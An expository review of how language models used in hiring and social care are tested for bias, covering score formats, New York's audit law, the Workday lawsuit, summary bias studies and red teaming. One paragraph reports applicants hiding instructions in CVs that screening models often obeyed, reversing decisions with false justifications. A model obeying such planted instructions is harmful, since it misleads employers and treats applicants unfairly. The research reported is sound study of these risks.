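A conventional scoring tool has one output, but a language model can give a yes or no, a mark out of five, a score out of 100 or a ranking, depending on what the deployer asks for, and the choice affects the result. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested six such formats on the same material. They used 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, in IT, law, hospital management, medicine and education, and 15 versions of a CV for each job, 210 in total. As in the previous study, the versions differed by one to three required or preferred qualifications. Fifteen experts checked samples of the CVs and agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgments, so the order used as ground truth is itself open to dispute.

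Four models evaluated each CV twenty times. The single-CV results below cover the removal of three required qualifications, which should lower any sensible assessment.

| Format | What the model returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Shortlist or reject | Fewer shortlistings in 2 to 12 of the 14 jobs, depending on the model |
| Category | 1 to 5 | Lower in 10 to 14 jobs |
| Score | 0 to 100 | Lower in 13 or 14 jobs |
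| Checklist | Each qualification present, absent or unclear | Models detected 26% to 87% of the removals |
| Pair | The stronger of two CVs, or a tie | Models favoured the CV shown second |
| List | A ranking of four CVs | The strongest CV did best when it came last |

MiniMax-M3, for example, gave a backend engineer's CV an average score of 72. Removing three of the required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time when asked for a yes-or-no answer. Gao and colleagues also asked for yes-or-no answers in their name-swap tests, so a name could slightly lower a model's score for a candidate without changing the results.

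Scores are more sensitive, but their meaning differs between models. Roy and colleagues found that the score at which each model's yes/no answers switched fell between 53 and 73. An employer that keeps a pass mark of 60 but changes models may get a different shortlist from the same applicants.

The order of the CVs had a large effect. All four models picked the stronger of two CVs significantly more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer can run each pair in both orders and discard contradictory answers, which doubles the number of queries. Four CVs have 24 possible orders, and a realistic pool of applicants has far too many to try. Shuffling the CVs protects groups from systematic disadvantage, but an individual applicant may still lose because of where their CV was placed. Group fairness measures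 do not detect this if it affects all groups equally.

Names had little effect on scores by comparison. The researchers scored CVs under 400 first names associated with five ethnic groups in the United States, and compared ten combinations of group and gender. They found 29 significant differences, all in Nemotron-3-Ultra, which gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's. Surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes made no significant difference on average in any model. Individual scores could still differ widely between surnames, which an applicant would have no way of knowing. GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened CV 55 under one surname and 78 under another, although it had scored the full CV 85 under both. A single comparison like this may be noise.

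Language models also receive both instructions and evidence as text. Some applicants hide instructions to the software in their CVs, and staff without the authority to waive a requirement may ask it to do so. Roy and colleagues found that unprotected models often complied. Clearly marking CV text and setting explicit rules about who may grant exceptions reduced this considerably, though more for some models than others.

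In 2,191 comparisons, attempts to instruct the model through an application reversed 93 decisions, and the model's stated justification contained new faults in all 93. In some, the model recorded a missing qualification as met. New faults appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 decisions that stayed the same. An employer that keeps the model's reasons as its record of a decision would therefore have the least reliable record in the cases that most need investigating. Conventional fairness audits do not check for this because they were designed for formulas that read fixed fields, where an applicant cannot insert an instruction.

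### New York's audit law and written summaries

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) made the impact ratio part of a legal duty. Employers in the city may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, as Mayuga (2025), head of the department that enforces the law, told the council. The auditor must be independent, and employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, and *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that they measure only disparate impact. A model could therefore pass even if it discriminates by age or fails a name-swap test.

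New York City's law applies to tools that issue a "simplified output", which the city's implementing rule defines as a prediction or classification. This may take the form of a score, a tag or category, a recommendation or a ranking. A language model used to score applicants clearly produces such an output. The rule excludes tools that only translate or transcribe existing text, but it does not mention summaries.

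A recruiter might use a model to condense each CV to half a page and read only the summaries. A summary that only condenses the CV is hard to fit into any of the four forms, so the tool probably falls outside the law even though it shapes every decision. But "worth interviewing" at the end of a summary is a recommendation, and "experienced team leader" might count as a tag, since the rule's examples include assigning a skill or trait to a candidate. A single phrase could therefore give two products different legal duties even if they influence the recruiter equally. Bias in the summaries themselves needs other tests, because there is no selection rate to calculate until the recruiter has decided.

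While the rule was still a draft, NYCLU (2023), a civil liberties organisation, raised a related objection to the exclusion for transcription. It pointed out that transcription tools have known racial biases and that their output may become the input of a scoring tool. A summary that one model writes and another scores could introduce bias in the same way.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools covers a score only if it "substantially assists or replaces" the employer's judgment. Under the city's rule, a score does this only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society objected that this definition might miss most employers who use these tools, because most tools on the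 market sort and score applicants before a human makes the final decision. Employers also judge for themselves whether they meet the definition. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, researchers named this discretion as one reason for low compliance. Another was that many employers do not record applicants' race and gender.

The calculation is also poorly suited to language models. For tools that give scores, the rule compares the share of each group scoring above the whole sample's median. Language models tend to give many candidates the same score, as the CV experiment with GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol showed. If 60 of 100 applicants score exactly 80, with 25 below and 15 above, the median is 80 and only those 15 are above it. The impact ratio then depends on very few people and does not reflect any difference between the 60 and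 the 25. The rule also takes its racial categories from the federal EEO-1 report, which the EEOC proposes to abolish.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a New York State Comptroller audit that judged the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but its hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. City staff found one problem among 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. The city department that enforces the law has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, so the law may become more demanding for employers.

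### Wider definitions in other states

Newer state laws depend less on the form of an AI system's output. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. The law's definition of AI expressly includes generative AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), so a biased summary could fall under the law if an employer uses it in such a decision. The law also requires employers to tell employees about the use of AI, but the state has postponed the rules on how to do so.

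California's regulations on automated-decision systems, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing ban on employment discrimination to software that makes a decision or helps a person make one. A language model's summary of an applicant fits that description more easily than it fits New York's. Employers must keep the related data for four years, and whether they tested for bias can count as evidence in a discrimination case.

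Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool. The state's human rights commission and courts may consider evidence of testing, but the Washington Legal Foundation notes that the law doesn't require a bias audit. Most of the law's notice requirements start in October 2027 and will apply when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, which it can be without outweighing every other criterion.

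Colorado's law is less settled. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes Colorado's law as requiring developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination in hiring. The 2024 act contained that duty, but Mills does not distinguish between the two laws' provisions.

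None of these laws prescribes a test designed for language models. An employer who wants evidence of testing could use an impact ratio, a name-swap test or both, and might get reassuring results from only one of them.

### The case against Workday

The most important US lawsuit about screening software, *Mobley v. Workday*, does not depend on whether a language model does the screening. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, after employers that used its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The discrimination claims now cover race, sex, age and disability. The disputed features compare CVs with job adverts, measure how well an application matches a vacancy, and bring past applicants to recruiters' attention.

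The defendant, Workday, supplies the screening tools, so the case tests who is responsible when an employer buys its screening from another company. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain her reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, so the law can apply even to applicants who live elsewhere. As an agent of the employers, Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employers are liable too. Lin also allowed an argument that the software picks up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because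 the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

The ruling settled whether the claims could proceed, and no court has yet found that the software discriminates. Workday calls the allegations false. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson said that customers keep full control of hiring and that the tools consider only job qualifications. Even if the tools do consider only qualifications, that would not answer a disparate impact claim. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal early against her decision that applicants can bring such claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Private plaintiffs can therefore still pursue disparate impact claims, which federal agencies have largely abandoned.

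More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants to pursue it together. She saw the central question as whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she held that evidence common to all of them could answer that question, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations.

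Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes filings of 10 November 2026 in which Workday asks the court to break up the group. Workday argues that there is no evidence its software ever scored or ranked most of the group's members. It says that customers switch on and configure the features individually, and that plaintiffs reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged do not include it.

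These are one side's arguments, but they point to gaps in the data needed to calculate an impact ratio. A name-swap test could avoid most of these gaps because the tester supplies the applicants. But it would only show how the software responds to a changed name or date of birth, and the plaintiffs have to prove what happened to real people. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

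## Bias in text that a person then acts on

When a language model summarises a CV or a social care file, a person still makes the decision. The summary lacks the class labels that group fairness measures rely on, as Chu, Wang and Zhang (2024) explain in their survey *Fairness in Large Language Models*.

A name-swap test is still possible, but summaries often differ in wording even when the name stays the same, so the tester needs a way to decide which differences matter.

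### Ways to score a text

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced what is still a common measure of summary quality. It counts the words or word sequences that a machine's summary shares with a reference summary, ideally one that a person wrote. One version, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order. Suppose the reference is "She cannot leave home without help" and the model writes "She can leave home without help". As a share of the reference, the overlap is

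5 shared words / 6 words in the reference = 0.83.

The model's sentence means the opposite of the reference. "She needs assistance to go out" means roughly the same as the reference but shares only one word with it, and scores 0.17.

Evaluators also use several measures that need no reference text:

- Sentiment. Software rates how positive or negative a text is. A positive summary probably helps a job applicant, but it could cost an older person support if it makes them seem to be coping.
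- Length. This is easy to measure, but a longer summary may contain more evidence or just more padding.
- Counts of chosen words. According to *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, one study found that GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness and achievement in recommendation letters for men. A count like this misses any word that the evaluator did not think to list.
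- Grading by another language model. The grader can take meaning into account, but Zollo and colleagues warn that such graders may put too much weight on style. A grader that sees the name may also be biased itself.

### CV summaries and a simulated manager

Zollo and colleagues designed an experiment to show that a model can score equally well on ROUGE for every group and still lead to unequal decisions. GPT-4o wrote 250 CVs for a social work job in New York, based on randomly drawn traits such as age, education and hobbies. The traits did not include race, ethnicity or close substitutes such as religion. The researchers then made four versions of each CV, one each with a stereotypically White, Black, Asian and Hispanic name, for a total of 1,000.

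Five small models, with between 2 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), summarised each file in two or three sentences. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the reference summaries and acted as the hiring manager, scoring each applicant from 1 to 10 on the summary alone. Applicants who scored at least 9 got an interview.

For every model, average ROUGE scores differed by no more than 0.02 between the groups. Llama-2-7B had the highest average score, so an employer relying on this test might well have chosen it and reported it as fair. But when given Llama-2-7B's summaries, the simulated manager invited White applicants about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic applicants. With summaries from Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap was under 2 points.

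The simulated manager also saw the names, so the bias could have come from the manager rather than the summaries. Zollo and colleagues checked this by having Llama-2-7B summarise the CVs without names and adding the names afterwards. The largest gap in interview rates between groups then fell from 5.2 percentage points to 2 (38.4% versus 36.4%). From this they conclude that the summaries were the main source of the bias.

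That conclusion rests on few cases. With 250 CVs per group, a gap of 5.2 percentage points is 13 interviews, and a gap of 2 points is five. The researchers report no significance test. If the groups had been separate samples, chance would have produced a gap of 13 interviews roughly one time in five. Using the same CVs for every group makes the comparison more sensitive, but the researchers also picked out the largest of several gaps, which is more likely to be partly due to chance. The summarising models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers do not claim that their simulated manager behaves like a real one. The experiment is better evidence that ROUGE can miss a problem than that current products have this problem.

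One pair of summaries shows how ROUGE can mislead. Qwen2-7B described "John Harris" as "dedicated and compassionate" in a summary of 1,009 characters. When the name on the same CV was "Diego Hernandez", its summary had 733 characters and left out "compassionate". The simulated manager interviewed only Harris, although the summary for Hernandez had the higher ROUGE score, 0.42 against 0.33. Sentiment, length and a count of words such as "caring" all favoured Harris. Across the whole experiment, Gemma-2-2B also scored as fairer than Llama-2-7B on measures of this kind, so they might have led an employer to the better choice. But with only five models, it is hard to know how reliably these measures predict decisions.

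### Larger studies of CV summaries

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, by comparing their summaries of the same CVs under names typical of Black and White women and men. In some tests, they also added awards and clubs that fitted each identity. They measured the summaries' reading ease, length, sentiment, subjectivity and "regard", which is how favourably a text portrays a group. For each measure and setting, they tested whether the average differed between groups.

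There were almost no differences by gender. Differences by race were most common with Mixtral 8x7B, where 16.76% of the tests were significant. An employer can't infer from this percentage how large the differences were or how many applicants they might affect.

The researchers also asked six recruitment professionals to choose between summaries made to differ in one respect. Four preferred summaries that put numbers on a candidate's achievements, and one preferred summaries without them. Three slightly preferred an emphasis on individual impact, while another strongly preferred an emphasis on the team. All five automated measures detected these differences, but they could not have been used to predict who would benefit, because that depended on which professional read the summary.

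Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Bias in the Tails*, in which four models wrote nearly one million summaries of synthetic CVs. The applicants' names were associated with eight combinations of race and gender. The first three sentences of each summary had to report facts from the CV, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant suited the job. Average length differed between groups by less than one word, and average sentiment by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

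In a minority of cases, however, the fourth sentence changed noticeably with the name. For one chief executive candidate, Llama-3.1-8B wrote of "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's and "staff management" when it was a Black man's. A classifier that estimates how far a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90, though many human readers would probably see less of a difference.

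The researchers then had two language models rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. They used 5,000 sets of eight summaries by Gemma, in which only the applicant's name had changed. The table gives the share of sets whose highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

| What the judge read | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The CV itself | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the fourth sentence of the summary | 14.0% | 20.6% |
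| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When the judges read the CVs, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence of the summary, this pattern almost disappeared, but ratings for the same applicant varied more. A group fairness test would find almost nothing wrong, although a different name could still lower an applicant's score by two points. When the judges read the whole summary, which is closer to what a recruiter would read, large differences were about as common as with the CVs, except in the tenth of sets where the fourth sentence varied most. Of those sets, 15.2% had a gap of at least two points, compared with 7.2% when the judges read the CVs.

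Names were also only part of the cause. Nghiem and colleagues ran each model on every file twice, using a different random seed (a number that sets the software's random choices) each time. When a new name greatly changed the fourth sentence, a new seed with the same name also did so in 72% to 88% of cases. No human recruiter took part, so it remains unclear whether any of these differences would change who gets an interview.

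### Summaries of social care records

The best evidence on care decisions comes from real files. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used descriptions of older people's needs that social workers at a London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. Llama 3 made a version of each text with the gender changed. Removing texts that would not make sense with the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, left 617 matched pairs.

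Four models summarised both versions of each text at six maximum lengths. Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (7 billion) dated from 2024, while BART and T5 dated from 2019 and served as a benchmark. Since the two versions of a text described identical needs, a model unaffected by gender should have used each word about equally often for women and men.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences in sentiment, themes or individual words. BART and T5 showed some differences, and Gemma showed the most.

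| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

The gap in physical health terms was only about 5%, but the wording sometimes differed considerably. In one pair, Gemma reported that the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications". In another, it described the man as living alone with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, and the woman as independent "despite her limitations".

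A check for fabrications would not have caught the gender differences in the summaries, which came mainly from Gemma leaving out or softening women's conditions. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary mentioned a condition absent from the original.

Both sentiment tools in the main analysis rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive. Councils allocate care according to need, so a more positive summary may mean less help, and readers could easily have mistaken the scores for evidence of bias against men. The two tools' scores were also barely correlated (0.09). Rickman rejected another tool because its scores changed when only the gender in a text changed.

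Statistical significance was also an unreliable guide to importance. BART used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet in one pair it wrote that a woman kept making unwise decisions about her care, and left this out for the man. A care worker who read that could act on it, even if such sentences are rare.

No care worker in the study made a decision from the summaries, so the effect on services is plausible but untested. The texts were also no longer than 500 words and came from one authority. Llama 3's good result may not apply to other material, since other researchers found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia content.

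### Standard bias benchmarks

An organisation without the means to run its own study might look at the developer's results on a standard bias test, such as the well-known Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) describes how BBQ gives the model a short passage about two people from different social groups and a multiple-choice question that touches on a stereotype. In one version the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". Google and Anthropic have both tested models with BBQ, but few users would ask a model for this kind of guess, such as which of two strangers is better at maths.

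*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether tests of this general kind predict bias in more realistic writing. The standard tests concerned gender and occupation. In one, the model had to say whom "he" or "she" referred to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. In another, the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words after a phrase such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English.

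The researchers used the same three measures for both kinds of test. For each of 40 occupations, let m be the share of texts about a man and f the share about a woman. Two of the measures are

skew = average of (m − f)

neutrality = average of |m − f|

A model that makes every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man has a skew of (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, which looks perfect, but a neutrality score of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the worst possible. The third measure compares how often the texts match the stereotype for each occupation with how often they contradict it.

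The middle-sized of the three Llama 2 models was the least biased on every standard test. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so low bias in bedtime stories is weak evidence of low bias in language exercises. Lum and colleagues compared only a few models, which are now old, and examined only one type of bias.

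More recent work mostly supports the same conclusion. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that stereotyping depends on the task, and that each common benchmark covers only one kind of task. *MIRAGE* (2026) measured anti-Muslim bias in six models when they completed a text and when they made decisions as agents. A prompt's two bias scores were weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.34. About 38% of the prompts that produced large bias in the decisions had produced little in the completed texts.

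*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It found that pairs of similar benchmarks generally agreed when they compared groups side by side, but seldom when they tested each group in isolation. Such agreement makes each benchmark look less arbitrary, but it does not show that either would have detected the way Gemma summarised women's care needs.

### What discrimination law can count

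A disparate impact claim over biased summaries can't be made until the recruiter's decisions have been recorded, and even then the four-fifths rule may not flag the problem. In the simulated hiring experiment, the most successful group got 96 interviews in the check without names. A group that got 13 fewer would have an impact ratio of 83/96, or 0.86, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

The interview records would also not show whether a gap came from the summaries, the recruiter's own preferences or real differences between applicants. An employer can only begin to separate these causes if it keeps the summaries and knows who relied on them. Having some recruiters work from the full CVs for comparison would also help.

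In social care, support varies in type and amount, so a fair comparison between women and men also has to account for how much each person needs. The evidence of need is in the case record, and Rickman warns that bias in generated documents can become part of that record. If a summary understates a woman's illness and a later auditor relies on it, her low level of support will look justified.

US federal policy documents from 2023 and 2024 told agencies to look for discriminatory outcomes from AI, but Zollo and colleagues say the documents gave no clear guidance on how to test for them. Developers and deployers can therefore choose, perhaps unintentionally, a measure that makes their system look good. The researchers call this "d-hacking" (discrimination hacking).

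### Measuring the effect on the decision

Zollo and colleagues propose that fairness tests should measure how a text influences the decision that follows. To test CV summaries, a tester could create matched CVs with different names, have the model summarise them, and assign the summaries to recruiters at random, with no recruiter seeing two versions of the same CV. The tester would then compare interview rates. Repeating the test with full CVs would show how much of any gap the recruiters would have produced without the model. The same design would work for other documents that staff act on, such as behaviour plans for pupils. The results would also depend on how often readers check a summary against the original.

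A test like this is expensive. Under the usual sample-size formula, a tester would need about 1,400 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between interview rates of 38% and 33%. Seshadri and colleagues use automated measures because recruiters' judgments are too expensive and slow to collect during a model's development. A simulated decision-maker is cheaper, but the two judges used by Nghiem and colleagues differed in how strongly they responded to the same sentences. A tester who relies on one should at least compare its decisions with a sample of human decisions.

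Experts can also read the generated text to look for bias. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of Large Language Model–Generated Nursing Care*, researchers generated 9,600 care plans with GPT-4 and had senior nurses rate the safety and completeness of 500. Experts can notice that a diagnosis is missing even when no word list includes it, but their ratings don't show what a busy colleague would do with the plan.

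Nghiem and colleagues also suggest a simple check for everyday use: summarising each CV twice under the same name and sending the CV to a person if the two summaries differ a lot. In their data, this would have flagged about three quarters of the cases in which a different name greatly changed the wording, and it does not require knowing the applicant's race or gender. The check would not detect a model that plays down women's illnesses in the same way every time.

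## Whether a general-purpose model can be tested for fairness

Every test described so far concerned one task, such as screening applicants or summarising care records, but developers sell the same language model for thousands of tasks. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can test such a model once and certify it as fair for all of them, because a general-purpose model cannot meet even one serious fairness measure across all its uses. This claim is stronger than the impossibility results for classifiers, which show only that certain fairness measures conflict when base rates differ.

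### The case for impossibility

The simplest approach to fairness is to keep the sensitive attribute out of the data. A lender can delete the gender column from its table of applicants. When couples noticed that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, offered a similar defense, saying that it did not base decisions on gender.

Sensitive attributes can't be removed from free text by deleting a column, as they can from a table. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a story in which Alice has an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, the reader can no longer tell why the trip was easy, or that Alice probably went to Brazil. Text also reveals attributes that nobody mentions. For instance, language models can guess people's age, location and gender from their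 Reddit profiles. Because developers publish little about their training data, outsiders could not check whether anyone had removed such attributes.

A search engine can be fair to the people who produce content by giving comparable websites comparable exposure in its rankings. The same standard works for a chatbot if the user asks for coffee shops in San Francisco, because the answer still sends customers to the shops. But if the user asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot may answer with information from websites without sending anyone to them, so there is no exposure to distribute fairly.

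The central argument concerns group fairness, which always relates to some population. The employer's tool in the earlier example had an impact ratio of 0.61 only because the two groups had different base rates. In a city where the same share of each group is qualified, its ratio would be 1. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might be used on. Users of a conventional tool can respond by testing it on the people in their own area. For a general-purpose model, it is unclear which population to choose, because its training text is not a database of people and their characteristics, and its users may live anywhere.

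The attributes that matter also vary between tasks. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. If a developer removed every attribute that is sensitive in some context, the model would have little information left for any task. Current methods also can't reliably remove an association for one task alone.

Other definitions of fairness have the same kind of problem. Individual fairness requires similar treatment of similar people, so someone has to define similarity for every task. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have got the same output if they had belonged to another group, so someone has to work out what else about them would have been different.

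Finally, a system that combines fair models can still be unfair. Suppose an employer uses one model to check applicants' experience and another to check their writing, and interviews those who pass both checks. Each model passes half of every group. If the same people in group A pass both checks, half of group A gets an interview, but if the two results are unrelated in group B, only a quarter of group B does. The impact ratio is then 0.5, although each model has a ratio of 1. Many AI products combine models. ChatGPT, for example, has used a separate model, DALL-E, to produce images. Anthis and colleagues see some promise in adding a model to make another model's output fairer, but they warn that the added model could reinforce its own blind spots.

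### From the model to a deployed system

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that new definitions of fairness might avoid these difficulties. The argument is also less specific to language models than the paper's title suggests. Populations differ for classifiers too, and combining two fair classifiers can produce an unfair result. People still consider a sepsis score testable because they expect it to be fair only at predicting sepsis. Developers offer language models for almost everything, however, so the argument is a good reason to reject any claim that a model is fair in general.

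The objection is much weaker when applied to testing one deployed system. A council that has a model summarise care records knows which residents the records describe, which of their attributes bear on their care, and how staff use the summaries. It can test the model together with the software around it, so it doesn't have to infer the system's fairness from that of its parts. The council can't keep gender out of the records, but hiding attributes was never a reliable safeguard. Selection rates still differed by race when Anzenberg and colleagues removed the names from CVs. Fairness to websites hardly arises here.

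Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend tests for specific contexts, and they want developers to share information about how people use their models. So their disagreement with those who would test complete applications is smaller than it first appears.

Their argument still mostly holds for conversational use. A benefits agency may know who its claimants are but not what they will ask its chatbot, which attributes will matter to the answer, or what they will do with the answer.

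### Degrees of freedom in the output

Patro and colleagues distinguish older from newer systems by their output. They define a system's degrees of freedom as the largest number of output values that can vary independently for a given input. A yes/no classifier has one degree of freedom, because if the answer is not "yes", it must be "no".

| System | Output | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based chatbot | A reply fixed by its rules | 0 |
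| Yes/no classifier | One of two classes | 1 |
| Classifier with n classes | One of n classes | n − 1 |
| Summariser that copies sentences | A fixed number of the text's n sentences | n − 1 |

Patro and colleagues prove these results for simplified versions of the older systems. They do not make such a calculation for language models, whose degrees of freedom they describe as high and not fixed in advance.

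One of their examples is translation from Hungarian, which uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". A rule-based translator might render a sentence about a doctor with "he/she", while a system that has learned from large amounts of text may pick "he". In another example, a summariser that copies sentences can only repeat what the source says about two contestants. One that writes its own sentences might add that one contestant has a strong chance of winning "as expected", which introduces a preference that was not in the source.

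The number of different outputs a system can produce helps explain why generated text is hard to score, but it is a poor guide to whether the system is fair. A summariser that only copies five sentences out of 100 can produce about 75 million different summaries. Although it writes no text of its own, it could share the main fault of Gemma's care summaries by always leaving out the sentences about women's illnesses.

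A language model with a simple output still differs from an older classifier because its input is open-ended. If the model may only answer yes or no about a job applicant, testers can calculate its selection rates in the usual way. But they can't test every possible input, as they could with a conventional tool that uses ten yes/no facts about each person and so has only 1,024 possible records. They have to test the language model on a sample of CVs, and the results may not apply to CVs with an unusual layout, in another language or with hidden instructions to the model.

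Patro and colleagues conclude that organisations need continuous monitoring that includes human judgment, and can't rely on periodic checks against fixed thresholds. They also argue against simply forcing general-purpose systems back into rigid outputs, because this would waste their abilities. That seems right for a writing assistant, but an organisation making an allocative decision might reasonably accept the loss to get an output it can count.

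### Red teaming as a fairness test

Red teaming seems well suited to chatbots because it requires no applicant pool, selection rate or outcome label. Testers write hostile prompts and count how often the model gives a harmful response. The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and several US policy documents have recommended red teaming. But Zollo and colleagues point out that developers and deployers are free to choose the method.

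Human attackers are expensive, so developers often have language models write the attacks. Zollo and colleagues examined how much the choice of attacking model matters. They gave seven models ten example questions, such as whether a certain group of people is useless, with a placeholder for the group's name. Each model wrote 1,000 new questions in the same style. The researchers replaced the placeholder with "women" and put the questions to four small chatbots: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2-7B. A classifier rated every sentence of each response for toxicity, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if any sentence scored at least 0.2.

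Across all seven sets of questions, Llama-3-8B appeared to be the chatbot most easily led into offensive statements about women. But when Mistral-7B wrote the questions, Llama-3-8B looked like the fairest of the four. A developer could reasonably have used only Mistral-7B and, based on the results, deployed the worst model. Zollo and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of attack and publishing the code and prompts so that others can repeat the test.

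The experiment is good evidence that rankings depend on the test, but its success rates do not estimate how often women would encounter such responses. The researchers adjusted the attacking models' settings by hand to get more harmful questions. They also told the chatbots they could be creative and negative, which an ordinary deployer would not do.

A successful attack does prove that a system can produce a certain harmful response. A failed attack proves much less. If 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%, because

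(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

That figure applies only to further attacks of the same kind, and another attacker may write very different ones. A toxicity score also doesn't measure most of what matters for fairness in schools or benefit offices, so a chatbot that politely steers girls away from engineering courses would probably pass a toxicity test.

### Longer conversations and different settings

Most tests send the model a single message, but pupils and patients usually ask several questions in a row. Zollo and colleagues therefore placed zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges before the hostile question. These exchanges covered school mathematics problems in one set of conversations and medical questions in another. The hostile questions concerned gay people this time, and two of the earlier attacking models wrote them.

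The researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The larger model seemed less discriminatory when it received the hostile question alone, but did worse than the smaller one after a few harmless exchanges. An organisation that tested them only with single messages might have picked the wrong model for a tutoring service.

The larger model wrote the earlier answers for both models, so it was continuing its own text while the smaller one was continuing another model's, which could have affected this result. The conversations were also sequences of unrelated questions, with no user reacting to the chatbot's answers. The experiment shows that a single-message result can fail to carry over, but it covered only two models from one family, so it can't establish how often this happens. A model that passes a test with five exchanges may also still behave badly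 after fifty.

Settings can also change the result. The third experiment used an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, and varied its "guidance scale". Zollo and colleagues say that raising this setting pulls images closer to known ones. They generated 128 images of women from each of four racial or ethnic groups and had a classifier score them for sexual content. At a setting of 3, the scores were similar across the groups. As the setting increased, the scores for Latina women rose quickly while the others changed little, and the gap was very large at 7 and above.

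Chatbots have no guidance scale, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about them. But deployers can often change a language model's temperature or system prompt, and users can sometimes add standing instructions. A developer's test result applies only to the configuration tested, so if deployers or users can change it, someone needs to test the range of settings they can reach or restrict them to a range that has passed.

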